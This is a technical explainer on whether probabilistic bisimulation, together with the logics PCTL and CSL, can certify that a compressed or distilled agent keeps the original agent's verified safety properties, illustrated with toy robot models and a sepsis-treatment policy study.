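# Can Probabilistic Bisimulation Certify That a Compressed or Distilled Agent Keeps the Safety Properties of the Original?

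## Agents, temporal properties and bisimulation

Probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence between the states of a system that moves at random. Two states are bisimilar when the same basic facts hold in both and both have the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined it in 1989, adapting an older idea about Markov chains. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading verification tools now use it to shrink models. These tools merge bisimilar states and then check the smaller model in place of the original.

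Developers of AI agents shrink the agent itself. A large neural network is slow and expensive to run, so they deploy a smaller one that behaves in nearly the same way. Suppose an engineer has proved that the large agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most one in a hundred. The proof covers only the large agent. A bisimulation might carry it over to the small one, and the success of merging states in verification makes this seem plausible. Whether it works depends on which two objects the bisimulation compares.

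### Environments, policies and compressed agents

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, one of them the initial state; a set A of actions; and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in each next state s′. A labelling function L attaches to each state a set of labels, which are basic facts such as "unsafe" or "goal". (MDPs for training agents also include rewards, but the safety properties below don't need them.)

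An MDP leaves open which action comes next. A policy, written π, settles that: it is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it observes, and in a neural policy a neural network computes the rule. Fix the policy and no choices remain. What is left is an ordinary random process, the induced Markov chain. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state, the chain has transition probabilities

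Pπ(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′),

where π(s) is short for the action that the policy picks on seeing whatever state s shows it. A policy that picks actions at random, with probabilities π(a | s), gives a weighted average instead:

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, verify stochastic policies, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent with memory breaks this condition unless its memory is included in the state.

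*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyzes a neural policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses an MDP that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records of sepsis patients. The MDP has 717 states, 25 actions and 112,821 transitions. Each action combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the policy receives 47 clinical measurements for each state. Fixing the policy leaves a chain with 35,045 transitions. On that chain, Storm, a model checker (a program that computes whether a model satisfies a given property), computed a survival probability of 0.8751, which is the highest any policy can achieve in this MDP. This probability is exact for the model, but it doesn't show how well the model's 716 patient clusters (the remaining state is an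 artificial starting point) represent real patients. Gross warns that policies verified on the model may not carry over to the clinic.

The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantisation, pruning and distillation as the most common compression methods.

- Quantisation stores the network's numbers with less precision. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* describes a move from 16 or 32 bits per number down to 8, 4 or even 2.
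- Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least to the output, or whole neurons, channels and layers.
- Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". The student usually learns from the teacher's softened outputs, meaning the probabilities that the teacher spreads over all the options, and not just from its top choice.

Developers often combine these methods, for example by distilling first and then quantising. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the order matters because each step can change which functions the network can compute. For verification, though, every method replaces the original agent's policy π with the compressed agent's policy π′ and leaves the environment unchanged.

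### Three temporal properties

Safety requirements for agents mostly concern what happens over time, and verification has a standard language for them, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula takes a condition on the path that a system follows and bounds the probability of that condition. The basic path conditions use F ("eventually") and U ("until"), with or without a limit on the number of steps. Three formulas cover most of what people want from a safe agent. The simplest is step-bounded safety:

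P≤0.01 [ F≤100 unsafe ]

This holds in a state if the system, starting there, reaches an unsafe state within 100 steps with probability at most 0.01. The manual of PRISM, another widely used model checker, has a similar example with a counter in place of a label. Its formula, `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, means that the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 steps is below 0.1. In discrete time such a bound counts transitions, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. Continuous-time models need bounds on elapsed time, and have their own decision processes (CTMDPs) and logic (CSL).

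Remove the step limit and the formula becomes unbounded safety:

P≤0.01 [ F unsafe ]

Removing the step bound changes the property substantially. If an agent runs forever and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering an unsafe state at each step, its probability of entering one within 100 steps is about 0.00995, which narrowly satisfies the step-bounded formula. But its probability of eventually entering one is 1.

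An agent that switches itself off at once may well satisfy both of these, which is why people also ask for the agent to reach a goal while avoiding danger:

P≥0.95 [ ¬unsafe U goal ]

Here the probability of reaching a goal state without first entering an unsafe state must be at least 0.95. Gross uses the same pattern for sepsis, with survival as the goal and severe organ dysfunction as the unsafe condition. In that MDP, the probability of surviving without severe organ dysfunction is between 0.2986 and 0.4667 under every policy, so neither the original agent nor any compressed one could meet a threshold of 0.95.

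### Bisimulation

Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives Larsen and Skou's definition for Markov chains with labels. Let R be an equivalence relation on the states, that is, a way of sorting them into classes. R is a probabilistic bisimulation if every pair of states s and t in the same class meets two conditions:

1. L(s) = L(t), so that the two states have the same labels.
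2. P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every class C of R, where P(s, C) = Σ P(s, s′) over all s′ in C.

Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class.

To apply the definition, one proposes a sorting of the states into classes, by guesswork or by algorithm, and then checks both conditions. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the classes appear in the test they have to pass. Condition 2 adds up probabilities over a whole class. If s moves to u with probability 0.3 and to v with probability 0.2, while t moves to u with probability 0.5, then s and t can still be bisimilar, provided that u and v are. This summing comes from the older idea of lumpability, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell used to decide when a Markov chain stays a Markov chain after its states are lumped together.

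For an MDP, the second condition requires P(s, a, C) = P(t, a, C) for every class C and every action a. Larsen and Skou's own formulation included such actions, according to *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2014).

So far, both states belong to one system. To compare two systems, we combine their states into a single system, with no transitions between the two halves, and look for a bisimulation on it. Katoen counts two chains as bisimilar when their starting distributions give the same probability to each class of this combined system. If each chain has a single initial state, this means that the two initial states are bisimilar.

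### Which two things are equivalent?

The same definition can be used to answer three different questions, which are easy to confuse. A toy example helps distinguish them. A delivery robot starts at a junction, where it can turn into a left or a right corridor. In either corridor, it can drive slowly, reaching the dock with probability 0.99 and crashing with probability 0.01, or drive fast, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The dock is labelled "goal", the crash state is labelled "unsafe", and the other states have no labels. The dock and crash states are final.

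Bisimulation can compare two states of the same environment. In the example, the two corridors are equivalent because each action has the same consequences in both. Research on reinforcement learning mostly uses bisimulation in this sense, often requiring equal rewards instead of equal labels. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) quotes a definition of this kind, in which two states match if every action yields the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each class of equivalent states.

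*Environment against model.* Here the question is whether an environment is equivalent to a smaller model of it. For example, merging the two corridors in the robot's five-state building gives an equivalent building with four states. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for this kind of reduction, so that one can solve the small MDP and use the solution in the large one. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves, for models of an agent's world, that every valid reduction merges only bisimilar states and that every bisimulation yields a valid reduction.

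In an *agent-against-agent* comparison, we check whether the original and compressed agents are equivalent when acting in the same environment. We compare two induced Markov chains, one from π and one from π′. Of the three comparisons, only this one addresses whether compression keeps an agent's safety properties.

Suppose the original robot turns left and drives slowly. One compressed version turns right and drives slowly. It disagrees with the original at the very first decision, and yet the two chains are bisimilar: match junction with junction, left corridor with right corridor, dock with dock and crash with crash, and both conditions hold. Another compressed version turns left, just like the original, and then drives fast. Its chain is not bisimilar to the original's, and its probability of crashing is ten times as high. So the rate at which a student copies its teacher's actions is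 a poor guide to bisimilarity. (If the two agree in every state that they can reach, the chains are of course identical. Short of that, a single disagreement may sit exactly where it does the damage.)

The equivalence of the two corridors doesn't help detect the fast robot, because it is a property of the building and holds whatever drives through it. The word "smaller" is also confusing here because it has two meanings. Merging bisimilar states gives a model with fewer states, while compressing an agent gives a network with fewer or coarser weights, and the chain it induces can have as many states as before, or more.

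In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a small latent model of an unknown continuous environment and get a distilled policy from the same training. Their bisimulation bounds relate the environment to the latent model, though a reader could take the title to mean that the distilled policy is guaranteed to behave like the original.

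Gross and Spieker (2024) compare agents directly in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They run a policy in a known MDP, build the induced chain and use Storm to compute the probability of a safety property. Then they prune the network and repeat the procedure in the same MDP. In a task called Avoidance, cutting all the connections from one input lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a road-crossing task, cutting one input lowered the probability of crossing safely only from 0.99 to 0.98, and in a taxi task the measured probability stayed at 1. This method doesn't use bisimulation, and each comparison covers only one property, so two agents with equal probabilities for it may still differ on another. A bisimulation between the two chains would cover every PCTL property at once.

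### A certificate covers only what the labels record

PCTL formulas are built from labels, so "every PCTL property" excludes any property that depends on something the labels leave out. The bisimulation doesn't capture such properties either.

Fatmi and colleagues note that if all states have the same label, all states are bisimilar. A single class containing every state meets both conditions, because the labels agree and each state moves to that class with probability 1. If we remove the labels "unsafe" and "goal" from the robot's building, the fast robot becomes bisimilar to the slow one. A certificate of their bisimilarity would be formally correct, but it would give no information about whether either robot reaches an unsafe state or the goal.

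Real labels can miss important differences in less obvious ways. An example in the PRISM manual defines "safe" as a temperature of at most 100 *or* an alarm that is on, and "fail" as a temperature above 100 with the alarm off. Suppose one agent holds a machine at 90 and another runs it at 150 forever with the alarm on. Every state either agent visits is "safe" and not "fail", so the agents are bisimilar if those are the only two labels, although few engineers would treat them as interchangeable.

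In the sepsis study, someone had to write the labels because the model checker works only on state numbers, not on the 47 measurements behind them. Gross labeled a state as severe organ dysfunction when its score on SOFA, the standard organ-failure scale, was above the 75th percentile. A patient just below that threshold therefore gets the same label as a patient far below it. Delgrange and colleagues face a similar problem with their latent model, and assume that the map from real states to latent states preserves labels.

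Actions are another common omission, because an induced chain records which states the system visits and not what the agent did to reach them. Gross labelled each state with the dose that the sepsis policy chooses there, and found that about 10% of trajectories include the maximum dose of both treatments at some point. Gross also labelled states with the input that most influences the policy's choice. In 93.4% of states, this was the fluid dose of the previous four hours, which suggests that the policy may largely be continuing earlier treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition. Neither the survival probability of 0.8751 nor a comparison of agents that used only the labels "survived" and "died" would reveal this.

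Each added label, however, makes bisimilarity harder to achieve. If the junction's label records the direction the robot takes, the compressed robot that turns right no longer matches the original, though it is exactly as safe. That mismatch should count against the compressed robot only if someone cares which corridor it uses.

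## Why bisimilar finite systems satisfy the same properties, and what a fixed policy changes

In a finite Markov chain, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Katoen shows that the same is true for PCTL*, a larger logic in which one probability bound can cover several path conditions, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger and never enters the loading bay". If a compressed agent's induced chain is bisimilar to the original agent's, every PCTL property proved for the original also holds for the compressed agent. If the chains aren't bisimilar, some PCTL formula holds for one agent and fails for the other.

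### The proof in both directions

PCTL builds its formulas from labels, using "not", "and" and probability bounds, and the proof follows the same construction. Bisimilar states have the same labels by definition. If they agree on Φ and on Ψ, they also agree on "not Φ" and on "Φ and Ψ". That leaves the formulas that bound the probability of a path condition. The main case is Φ U≤k Ψ: the system reaches a state where Ψ holds within k steps, passing only through states where Φ holds. (F≤100 unsafe is the special case in which Φ is always true.)

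Write xₖ(s) for the probability of this condition, starting from s. It is 1 if Ψ holds in s. It is 0 if neither Φ nor Ψ holds in s, or if Ψ fails there and no steps remain. Otherwise the system takes one step and has k − 1 left:

xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all states s′.

Now suppose that bisimilar states have equal values of xₖ₋₁. Each class C then has a single value xₖ₋₁(C), and we can add up the terms class by class:

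xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, C) · xₖ₋₁(C), summed over all classes C.

Only the probabilities P(s, C) still depend on s, and the definition of bisimulation makes them equal for bisimilar states. So bisimilar states have equal values of xₖ as well, and by induction this holds for every k. The probability without a step limit is the limit of xₖ as k grows, so it is also equal for bisimilar states.

The same sum explains why a model checker can work on the quotient. In the quotient, the probability of moving from class B to class C is P(s, C), which is the same for every state s in B. The calculation therefore produces the same numbers on the quotient as on the full chain.

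For the converse, group together the states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas. This grouping turns out to be a bisimulation. States in one group have the same labels, because each label is itself a formula. For the probabilities, take any group C. There are finitely many other groups, and each differs from C on some formula. Joining these formulas with "and", after negating some where necessary, gives a formula Φ_C that holds in C and nowhere else. Suppose that s and t are in the same group, but s moves to C with probability 0.3 and t with probability 0.4. Then the formula

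P≤0.3 [ X Φ_C ],

where X means "at the next step", holds in s and fails in t. That contradicts the assumption that s and t satisfy the same formulas.

Katoen proves that a very small part of PCTL is enough for this direction: labels, "and", "or", and upper bounds on next-step probabilities. So whenever two agents' chains are not bisimilar, some fairly simple formula is true of one and false of the other. But that formula may not concern safety. It may only describe one robot reaching its dock a step earlier.

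### Partition refinement

Tools find the classes with an algorithm called partition refinement, which starts with too few classes and splits them only when it has to:

1. Put all states with the same labels into one block.
2. Look for a "splitter", a block that the states of some block B enter with different probabilities.
3. Split B so that states stay together only if they enter the splitter with the same probability.
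4. Repeat until no splitter remains.

Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section always drives slowly. The junction and the two corridors have no labels, so they start in one block, while the dock and the crash state each start in their own. Both corridors lead to the dock with probability 0.99, but the junction doesn't lead there directly. The dock is therefore a splitter, and the junction gets its own block. The two corridors now have the same probability of leading to each block, so the algorithm stops with four classes.

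To compare two agents, we run the algorithm on both induced chains together and check whether the two initial states end up in the same block. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states. For two sepsis policies in Gross's MDP, the combined system would have about 1,400 states, which is tiny for this field.

*Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007) measured what merging saves by checking standard models with and without merging their states first. The table gives some of the results for discrete-time models.

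| Model | States before | States after | Time to check the original | Time to merge and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, a protocol for anonymous browsing | 2,464,168 | 221 | 20.6 s | 4.2 s |
| Leader election in a ring of four nodes | 196,622 | 10 | 0.165 s | 0.175 s |
| Mutual exclusion, five processes, using all labels | 308,800 | 18,501 | 0.84 s | 3.0 s |
| The same, merging for one property | 308,800 | 2,159 | 0.84 s | 0.51 s |
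| Polling server with 15 stations, merging for one property | 737,280 | 45 | 32.1 s | 0.58 s |

The reductions in size are often very large, but they don't always save time. In the mutual exclusion model, merging on all labels took more than three times as long as checking the original. In one continuous-time model, a quotient with half as many states took longer to check than the full chain, because the numerical method needed far more iterations to converge.

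"Merging for one property" means that the algorithm starts from blocks relevant to a single formula instead of from all the labels. To check whether the system reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm can start with three blocks: states where this is certain, states where it is impossible, and all other states. In the polling server, ordinary bisimulation merged no states, while this version reduced 737,280 states to 45. However, the quotient preserves only formulas built from the ones that defined the starting blocks. This may be a good tradeoff for a compressed agent if people care about one safety property and don't need the rest of PCTL.

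All of this assumes that someone can write the chain down. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker say the main drawback of these algorithms is that they typically need the entire reachable state space.

### When choices are still open

An MDP does not specify how actions are chosen, so a formula about probabilities needs a convention for which policies it covers. Under the usual convention, P≤0.1 [ F unsafe ] holds in a state if the bound holds under every scheduler, the verification term for a policy. A scheduler may choose actions at random and use the history of the run.

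Bisimilar states still satisfy the same formulas under this convention. The proof needs only one change, which is to take the largest value over all actions at each step (or the smallest, for lower bounds):

xₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, C) · xₖ₋₁(C).

If s and t are bisimilar, each action leads to each class with the same probability from s as from t, so the maximum is the same.

The converse fails, however. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, give an example with two states, s and r, that have the same labels. Each leads to three final states, which have different labels. From s there are two options, with these probabilities of reaching the three final states:

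- 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4
- 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1

State r has the same two options as s, plus a third that leads to the final states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The third option never raises the maximum or lowers the minimum probability of reaching any final state or combination of them. Every bound that holds under all schedulers at s therefore also holds at r, and the two states satisfy the same PCTL and PCTL* formulas.

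But r and s aren't bisimilar, even under a looser definition that lets s match an option of r with a random mix of its own options. To reach the first final state with probability 0.4, s has to mix its two options evenly. It then reaches the second with probability 0.35 instead of the required 0.3.

(With named actions, as in the previous section's definition, there is an even simpler counterexample. Swap the names "slow" and "fast" in one of the robot's corridors. No PCTL formula changes its truth value, since PCTL doesn't mention actions, but the corridors are no longer bisimilar.)

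This matters for agents because PCTL on an MDP concerns only the best and worst cases, and a trained policy may well produce neither. A policy that takes the extra option at r produces a distribution of outcomes that no policy can produce at s.

### How a policy can undo a merge

Suppose the delivery robot's two corridors are aisles, one dim and one bright. As before, the robot collides with probability 0.01 when driving slowly and 0.10 when driving fast. Like the corridors, the aisles are bisimilar in the MDP. The formula P≤0.10 [ F collision ] holds in both, meaning no policy collides with probability above 0.10. A model checker could merge the aisles before checking this and get the right answer.

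Now let a neural network drive. It receives a camera image, and it has learned to go slowly in dim light and fast in bright light. Its induced chain has the probabilities

Pπ(dim, collision) = 0.01 and Pπ(bright, collision) = 0.10.

The aisles aren't bisimilar in this chain, because the formula P≤0.05 [ F collision ] holds in the dim aisle and fails in the bright one. If an engineer merges the aisles before adding the network, the network needs a camera image for the merged aisle. With a dim image, the calculation gives a collision probability of 0.01 for both aisles, but the true probability for the bright one is 0.1. The merge was correct for the environment, but it removed a difference that the network responds to. This can happen because labels determine what a bisimulation must respect, and a policy can respond to anything in its observations.

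It is sound to reduce the environment before verifying a learned policy if the claim is about all policies. If every policy collides with probability at most 0.10, so does the network and any compressed version of it, and there is no need to compare the two agents. But such a claim may be too weak to be useful. If the requirement is 0.05, the bound of 0.10 doesn't show that even a robot that always drives slowly meets it.

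Reduction is also sound when the policy treats merged states alike, that is, when π(a | s) = π(a | t) for every action a and every pair of bisimilar states s and t. Then, for every class C,

Pπ(s, C) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, C) = Σₐ π(a | t) · P(t, a, C) = Pπ(t, C),

so a bisimulation of the MDP is also a bisimulation of the induced chain. In a finite model, an engineer can check this condition by running the network once on each state and comparing its outputs within each class.

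The engineer has to repeat the check for the compressed agent. Suppose the original network goes slowly in both aisles, so that merging them is safe. Quantisation might change the network's response to brightness enough that the compressed agent goes fast in the bright aisle. The old quotient would still give a collision probability of 0.01, which would be wrong for the compressed agent.

*Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Kiefer and Tang, 2020) gives a fast algorithm for finding states that remain bisimilar under every policy that looks only at the current state. The algorithm is partition refinement with a stricter test. Two different states may share a block only if every action available in either of them leads to each block with the same probabilities, so that the choice of action makes no difference. The two aisles fail this test because slow and fast driving have different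 consequences. Merging states that pass is safe for every such policy, but states where the agent's decisions matter cannot be merged this way.

Kiefer and Tang also construct a single policy that separates every pair of states separable by any such policy. This policy sometimes has to act at random. In one of their examples, two states are bisimilar under every deterministic policy but not under some randomised ones. So testing a merge only against deterministic policies is not enough if the compressed agent samples its actions.

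Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* when they varied a chain's probabilities without adding transitions. If two states stay bisimilar under all such changes up to some size, however small, they stay bisimilar under all such changes of any size. So if an agent samples its actions, a slight shift in its probabilities after compression can break any exact match that depended on the values of those probabilities.

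### Weaker relations that may be enough for safety

Bisimulation preserves all of PCTL in both directions, but an engineer who wants to know whether a compressed agent is safe may need a much weaker guarantee. The compressed agent only has to be no more dangerous than the original, which suggests that a one-way relation could be enough.

The standard one-way relation is called simulation (unrelated to running a simulator). State t simulates state s if t can match every move of s and the states that follow are again related in this way. t may also have moves that s can't match. In the example from Song and colleagues, r simulates s because r has both of the options that s has. Any scheduler starting from s has a counterpart starting from r, with the same probabilities. So if a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state holds under every scheduler at r, it also holds under every scheduler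 at s, but a bound that holds at s need not hold at r.

For two fixed agents, simulation is no weaker than bisimulation as long as related states must have equal labels. The definition of bisimulation that Fatmi and colleagues use shows why. For related states s and t, it requires a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the moves of s with the moves of t. The coupling preserves each state's transition probabilities, and every pair that occurs must consist of related states. A simulation between two Markov chains requires the same kind of coupling. That coupling also matches the moves of t with the moves of s, so two chains related by simulation are already bisimilar.

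To get a useful one-way comparison, we have to relax the condition on labels. Let the original agent be in an unsafe state while the compressed agent is in a safe one, but never the reverse. Suppose that the original robot drives fast in an aisle and the compressed one drives slowly. Their outcomes can be paired like this:

- With probability 0.90, both robots dock.
- With probability 0.09, the original collides and the compressed robot docks.
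- With probability 0.01, both robots collide.

The compressed robot never collides in a pair where the original docks. Although the two robots aren't bisimilar, this pairing proves that any upper bound on the original's collision probability also holds for the compressed robot. If such a pairing exists at every step, it preserves upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with or without a step limit. It doesn't guarantee that lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal are preserved, because a compressed robot that never moves would also meet this condition. Preserving those bounds also requires the compressed robot to be at the goal whenever the original is, as it is here.

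*Trace equivalence* relaxes bisimulation in a different way. Two states are trace equivalent if they give the same probability to every set of label sequences, so that nobody who watches only the labels can tell them apart. Bisimilar states are always trace equivalent, but the converse fails. Suppose one robot takes a step down an aisle and then collides with probability 0.01. In another robot, the brakes fail during that first step with probability 0.01, which makes a collision certain, and otherwise they hold and the robot is sure to dock. If no label records the state of the brakes, both robots produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities. They aren't bisimilar, however, and the following formula distinguishes them:

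P≤0 [ X P≥0.5 [ X collision ] ]

It means that, after one step, the robot is never in a state where its probability of colliding at the next step is 0.5 or more. This is true of the first robot but not the second.

That difference matters if people can act on it. A supervisor who inspects the second robot halfway down the aisle can find the failed brakes and stop it, while inspecting the first robot reveals nothing. But the three properties from the previous section (step-bounded safety, unbounded safety, and reaching a goal while avoiding danger) each place a single probability bound on a condition about labels, so trace equivalence preserves them all. Bisimulation is needed only for formulas that put one probability bound inside another, like the one about the brakes. Kiefer and Tang note that a linear-algebra algorithm decides whether two given finite chains are trace equivalent in polynomial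 time. If two agents are not bisimilar, it is worth checking whether they are trace equivalent before concluding that compression has changed a safety property.

Both relations still require the agents to match step by step. A compressed robot that pauses for one step before docking is neither bisimilar nor trace equivalent to one that doesn't pause. *Weak bisimulation* ignores steps that leave the labels unchanged, so it would match these two robots. It preserves formulas without a step limit, such as P≤0.01 [ F unsafe ], but not the 100-step version, because a robot that pauses may postpone a collision past the hundredth step. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes weak bisimulation along with its exact and approximate relatives.

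## Continuous-time decision processes

A bound on the number of steps is a bound on time only if every step takes equally long. Machines break down at irregular intervals, and their safety requirements are usually stated in hours. Continuous-time Markov decision processes (CTMDPs) model such systems. Bisimulation for CTMDPs also requires that transitions out of bisimilar states occur at the same rate.

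### Rates, delays and CSL

A CTMDP has rates where an MDP has transition probabilities. Suppose that an action in some state leads to one next state at a rate of 15 per hour and to another at a rate of 5 per hour. The two transitions race, and the one that fires first decides where the system goes. The sum of the rates is the exit rate, here 20 per hour:

E(s, a) = Σ R(s, a, s′), summed over all states s′.

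The system leaves s within time t with probability 1 − e^(−E(s, a)·t), so in this example it waits three minutes on average. It then goes to s′ with jump probability R(s, a, s′) / E(s, a), which is 0.75 for the first state. The delay is memoryless, meaning the time already spent waiting does not affect how much longer the system waits.

A continuous-time Markov decision process becomes a continuous-time Markov chain under a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Neuhäußer, Stoelinga and Katoen (2009) point out in *Delayed Nondeterminism in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* that this may not hold for a policy that picks at random. If the actions it picks from in a state have different exit rates, the delay in that state is a mixture of exponential distributions, which is not itself exponential. Including the chosen action in the state solves this problem.

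The logic CSL has the same form as PCTL, but its bounds refer to real time. The formula

P≤0.1 [ F≤10 failed ]

now means that the system fails within 10 hours with probability at most 0.1. CSL can also limit the fraction of time that a system spends in some state in the long run, for example by requiring that it is out of service less than 1% of the time.

### When compression changes only the timing

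People compress agents partly to make them faster, so timing is one of the first things to change. Suppose the original agent handles one job per hour on average, and each job breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The compressed agent makes the same decisions but handles two jobs per hour.

The jump probabilities are identical. Both agents break the machine within 100 jobs with probability 0.634, and both break it eventually with probability 1. Any PCTL formula about the sequence of jobs is true of both or of neither. But the failure rates are 0.01 and 0.02 per hour, and these give different probabilities of failure within 10 hours:

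- original agent: 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095
- compressed agent: 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.181

The CSL formula above holds for the original agent and fails for the compressed one. Whether this matters depends on the requirement. The faster agent is no more dangerous if the machine processes 100 jobs and then stops, but the risk nearly doubles if the machine runs for a 10-hour shift.

### Why strong bisimulation preserves CSL

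*Bisimulation and Logical Preservation for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Neuhäußer and Katoen, 2007) defines strong bisimulation as for MDPs, but with rates in place of probabilities. Related states s and t must satisfy R(s, a, C) = R(t, a, C) for each action a and each class C, where R(s, a, C) is the total rate from s into C under a. Summing over the classes shows that s and t have equal exit rates, and dividing by the exit rate gives equal jump probabilities. The two agents above fail this test because one works twice as fast.

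Neuhäußer and Katoen prove that strongly bisimilar states satisfy the same CSL formulas. A certificate needs this implication rather than its converse, as with PCTL in discrete time.

As with PCTL on MDPs, a CSL formula covers all schedulers, which can now also use the time spent in each state. The proof therefore has to turn any scheduler that starts from t into one that starts from s and produces the same probabilities. It does this through the quotient. Where the original scheduler treats merged states differently, the quotient's scheduler averages its choices, weighted by the probability of each history. In one of the paper's examples, the system starts in one of two bisimilar states with probabilities 1/4 and 2/3 (and otherwise somewhere else). The scheduler picks action α with probability 2/3 in the first state and 1/4 in the second. In the merged state, the quotient's scheduler picks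 α with probability

(1/4 · 2/3 + 2/3 · 1/4) / (1/4 + 2/3) = 4/11.

The same averaging would fix the merge of the dim and bright aisles in the previous section. If the robot enters each aisle half the time, the averaged policy drives fast half the time in the merged aisle, and the overall collision probability is correctly 0.055. But the engineer has to run the network in the full model to get the weights, so averaging doesn't save any work.

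The proof also needs schedulers to be measurable. Histories contain real-valued times, so there are uncountably many of them, and the sums in the discrete proof become integrals. If a scheduler takes the risky action exactly when the elapsed time belongs to a set with no well-defined length, the integral for "fails within 10 hours" may not exist, which would leave the formula without a truth value. Neuhäußer and Katoen exclude such schedulers. They also show that the set of paths satisfying any CSL path condition has a well-defined probability, and that infinitely many jumps in a finite time have probability zero. A neural policy on finitely many states meets the condition on schedulers, because ordinary network layers compute measurable functions of elapsed time. Measurability is a more serious concern when states are continuous.

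### How much reduction CSL allows

If the converse holds, meaning that states satisfying the same CSL formulas are always bisimilar, then no merge coarser than bisimulation preserves all of CSL, and an engineer who needs a smaller model has to give up some formulas. If it fails, the bisimulation quotient may separate states that CSL can't distinguish.

In CTMDPs, as in MDPs, two states can satisfy the same logical formulas without being bisimilar. *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Zhang and Godskesen, 2012) shows this even for a looser bisimulation that ignores action names and lets a state mix its transitions of equal rate. The counterexample uses the states s and r from the previous section, where r has one extra option. If all delays have rate 1, s and r are not bisimilar, but they satisfy the same CSL formulas. For example,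 the highest probability of reaching the second or third final state between times a and b is 0.7 · (e^(−a) − e^(−b)) from both.

CSL can tell the states apart if we change the example slightly, so that the third final state instead moves on at rate 1 to a new state with its own label. The probability of reaching either the second final state or the new state within one time unit is then 0.295 or 0.279 with the two options of s, but 0.269 with the extra option of r. A lower bound of 0.275 therefore holds at s and fails at r. PCTL still can't separate the states, because a step bound either allows the second jump or rules it out. Under a time bound, the second jump happens with some intermediate probability, which gives the outcomes different weights.

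Song and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call a state *2-step recurrent* if it meets three conditions:

1. It has more than two possible next states.
2. Its labels or exit rates differ from those of some state reachable from it.
3. It has a transition after which nothing new can happen at the following jump: from wherever the transition leads, the system can only stay among equivalent states or return to a state equivalent to the starting one.

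In a CTMDP without 2-step recurrent states, two states satisfy the same CSL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. Song and colleagues found no 2-step recurrent states in four models from the literature, including one of the European Train Control System, or in the PRISM benchmark MDPs with their probabilities read as rates. However, it is easy to construct an agent model that has one. For example, a robot is in a 2-step recurrent state just before its last manoeuvre if that manoeuvre can end in docking, collision or breakdown, all of them final.

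A richer logic, CSL*, removes the exception. It allows one probability bound to cover a combination of timed conditions, such as "reach the first final state after time 0.6 or later, or the third after time 1 or later". In the unmodified example, the highest probability of meeting this condition is 0.312 from s and 0.330 from r. Song and colleagues prove that, in every CTMDP, two states satisfy the same CSL* formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. PCTL*, the discrete-time counterpart of CSL*, doesn't have this property.

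These exceptions don't matter for two fixed agents, because their induced chains contain no unresolved choices. On finite continuous-time chains, CSL equivalence coincides with bisimilarity, just as PCTL equivalence does in discrete time.

### Uniformisation and what a scheduler can see

Model checkers usually compute time-bounded probabilities by *uniformisation*, which makes all states jump at the same rate q, chosen to be at least as high as every exit rate. Each jump from a state with exit rate E leads back to the same state with probability 1 − E/q. The number of jumps within time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt, and the outcome of each jump can be analysed in discrete time.

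Uniformising the two agents at two jobs per hour turns their difference in speed into a difference in probability. The original agent now breaks the machine with probability 0.005 per jump and the compressed agent with probability 0.01, so even the discrete-time definition of bisimulation distinguishes them. The self-loops that uniformisation adds change what counts as "the next jump", but they preserve the truth of CSL formulas that don't use the next-step operator. Song and colleagues define weak bisimulation for CTMDPs as strong bisimulation after uniformisation.

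When choices are still open, the result also depends on what the scheduler can see and when it can act. Neuhäußer and colleagues give an example with two actions, both with exit rate 3. The quick action leads straight to a target with probability 1/3 and otherwise to a dead end. The slow one leads to an intermediate state, from which the system reaches the target at rate 1. With one time unit left, a scheduler that must commit on entering the state does best with the slow action, and reaches the target in time with probability 0.473. A *late* scheduler, which can change its choice while waiting, starts with the slow action and switches to the quick one if no transition has occurred by time 0.595. This raises the probability to 0.488.

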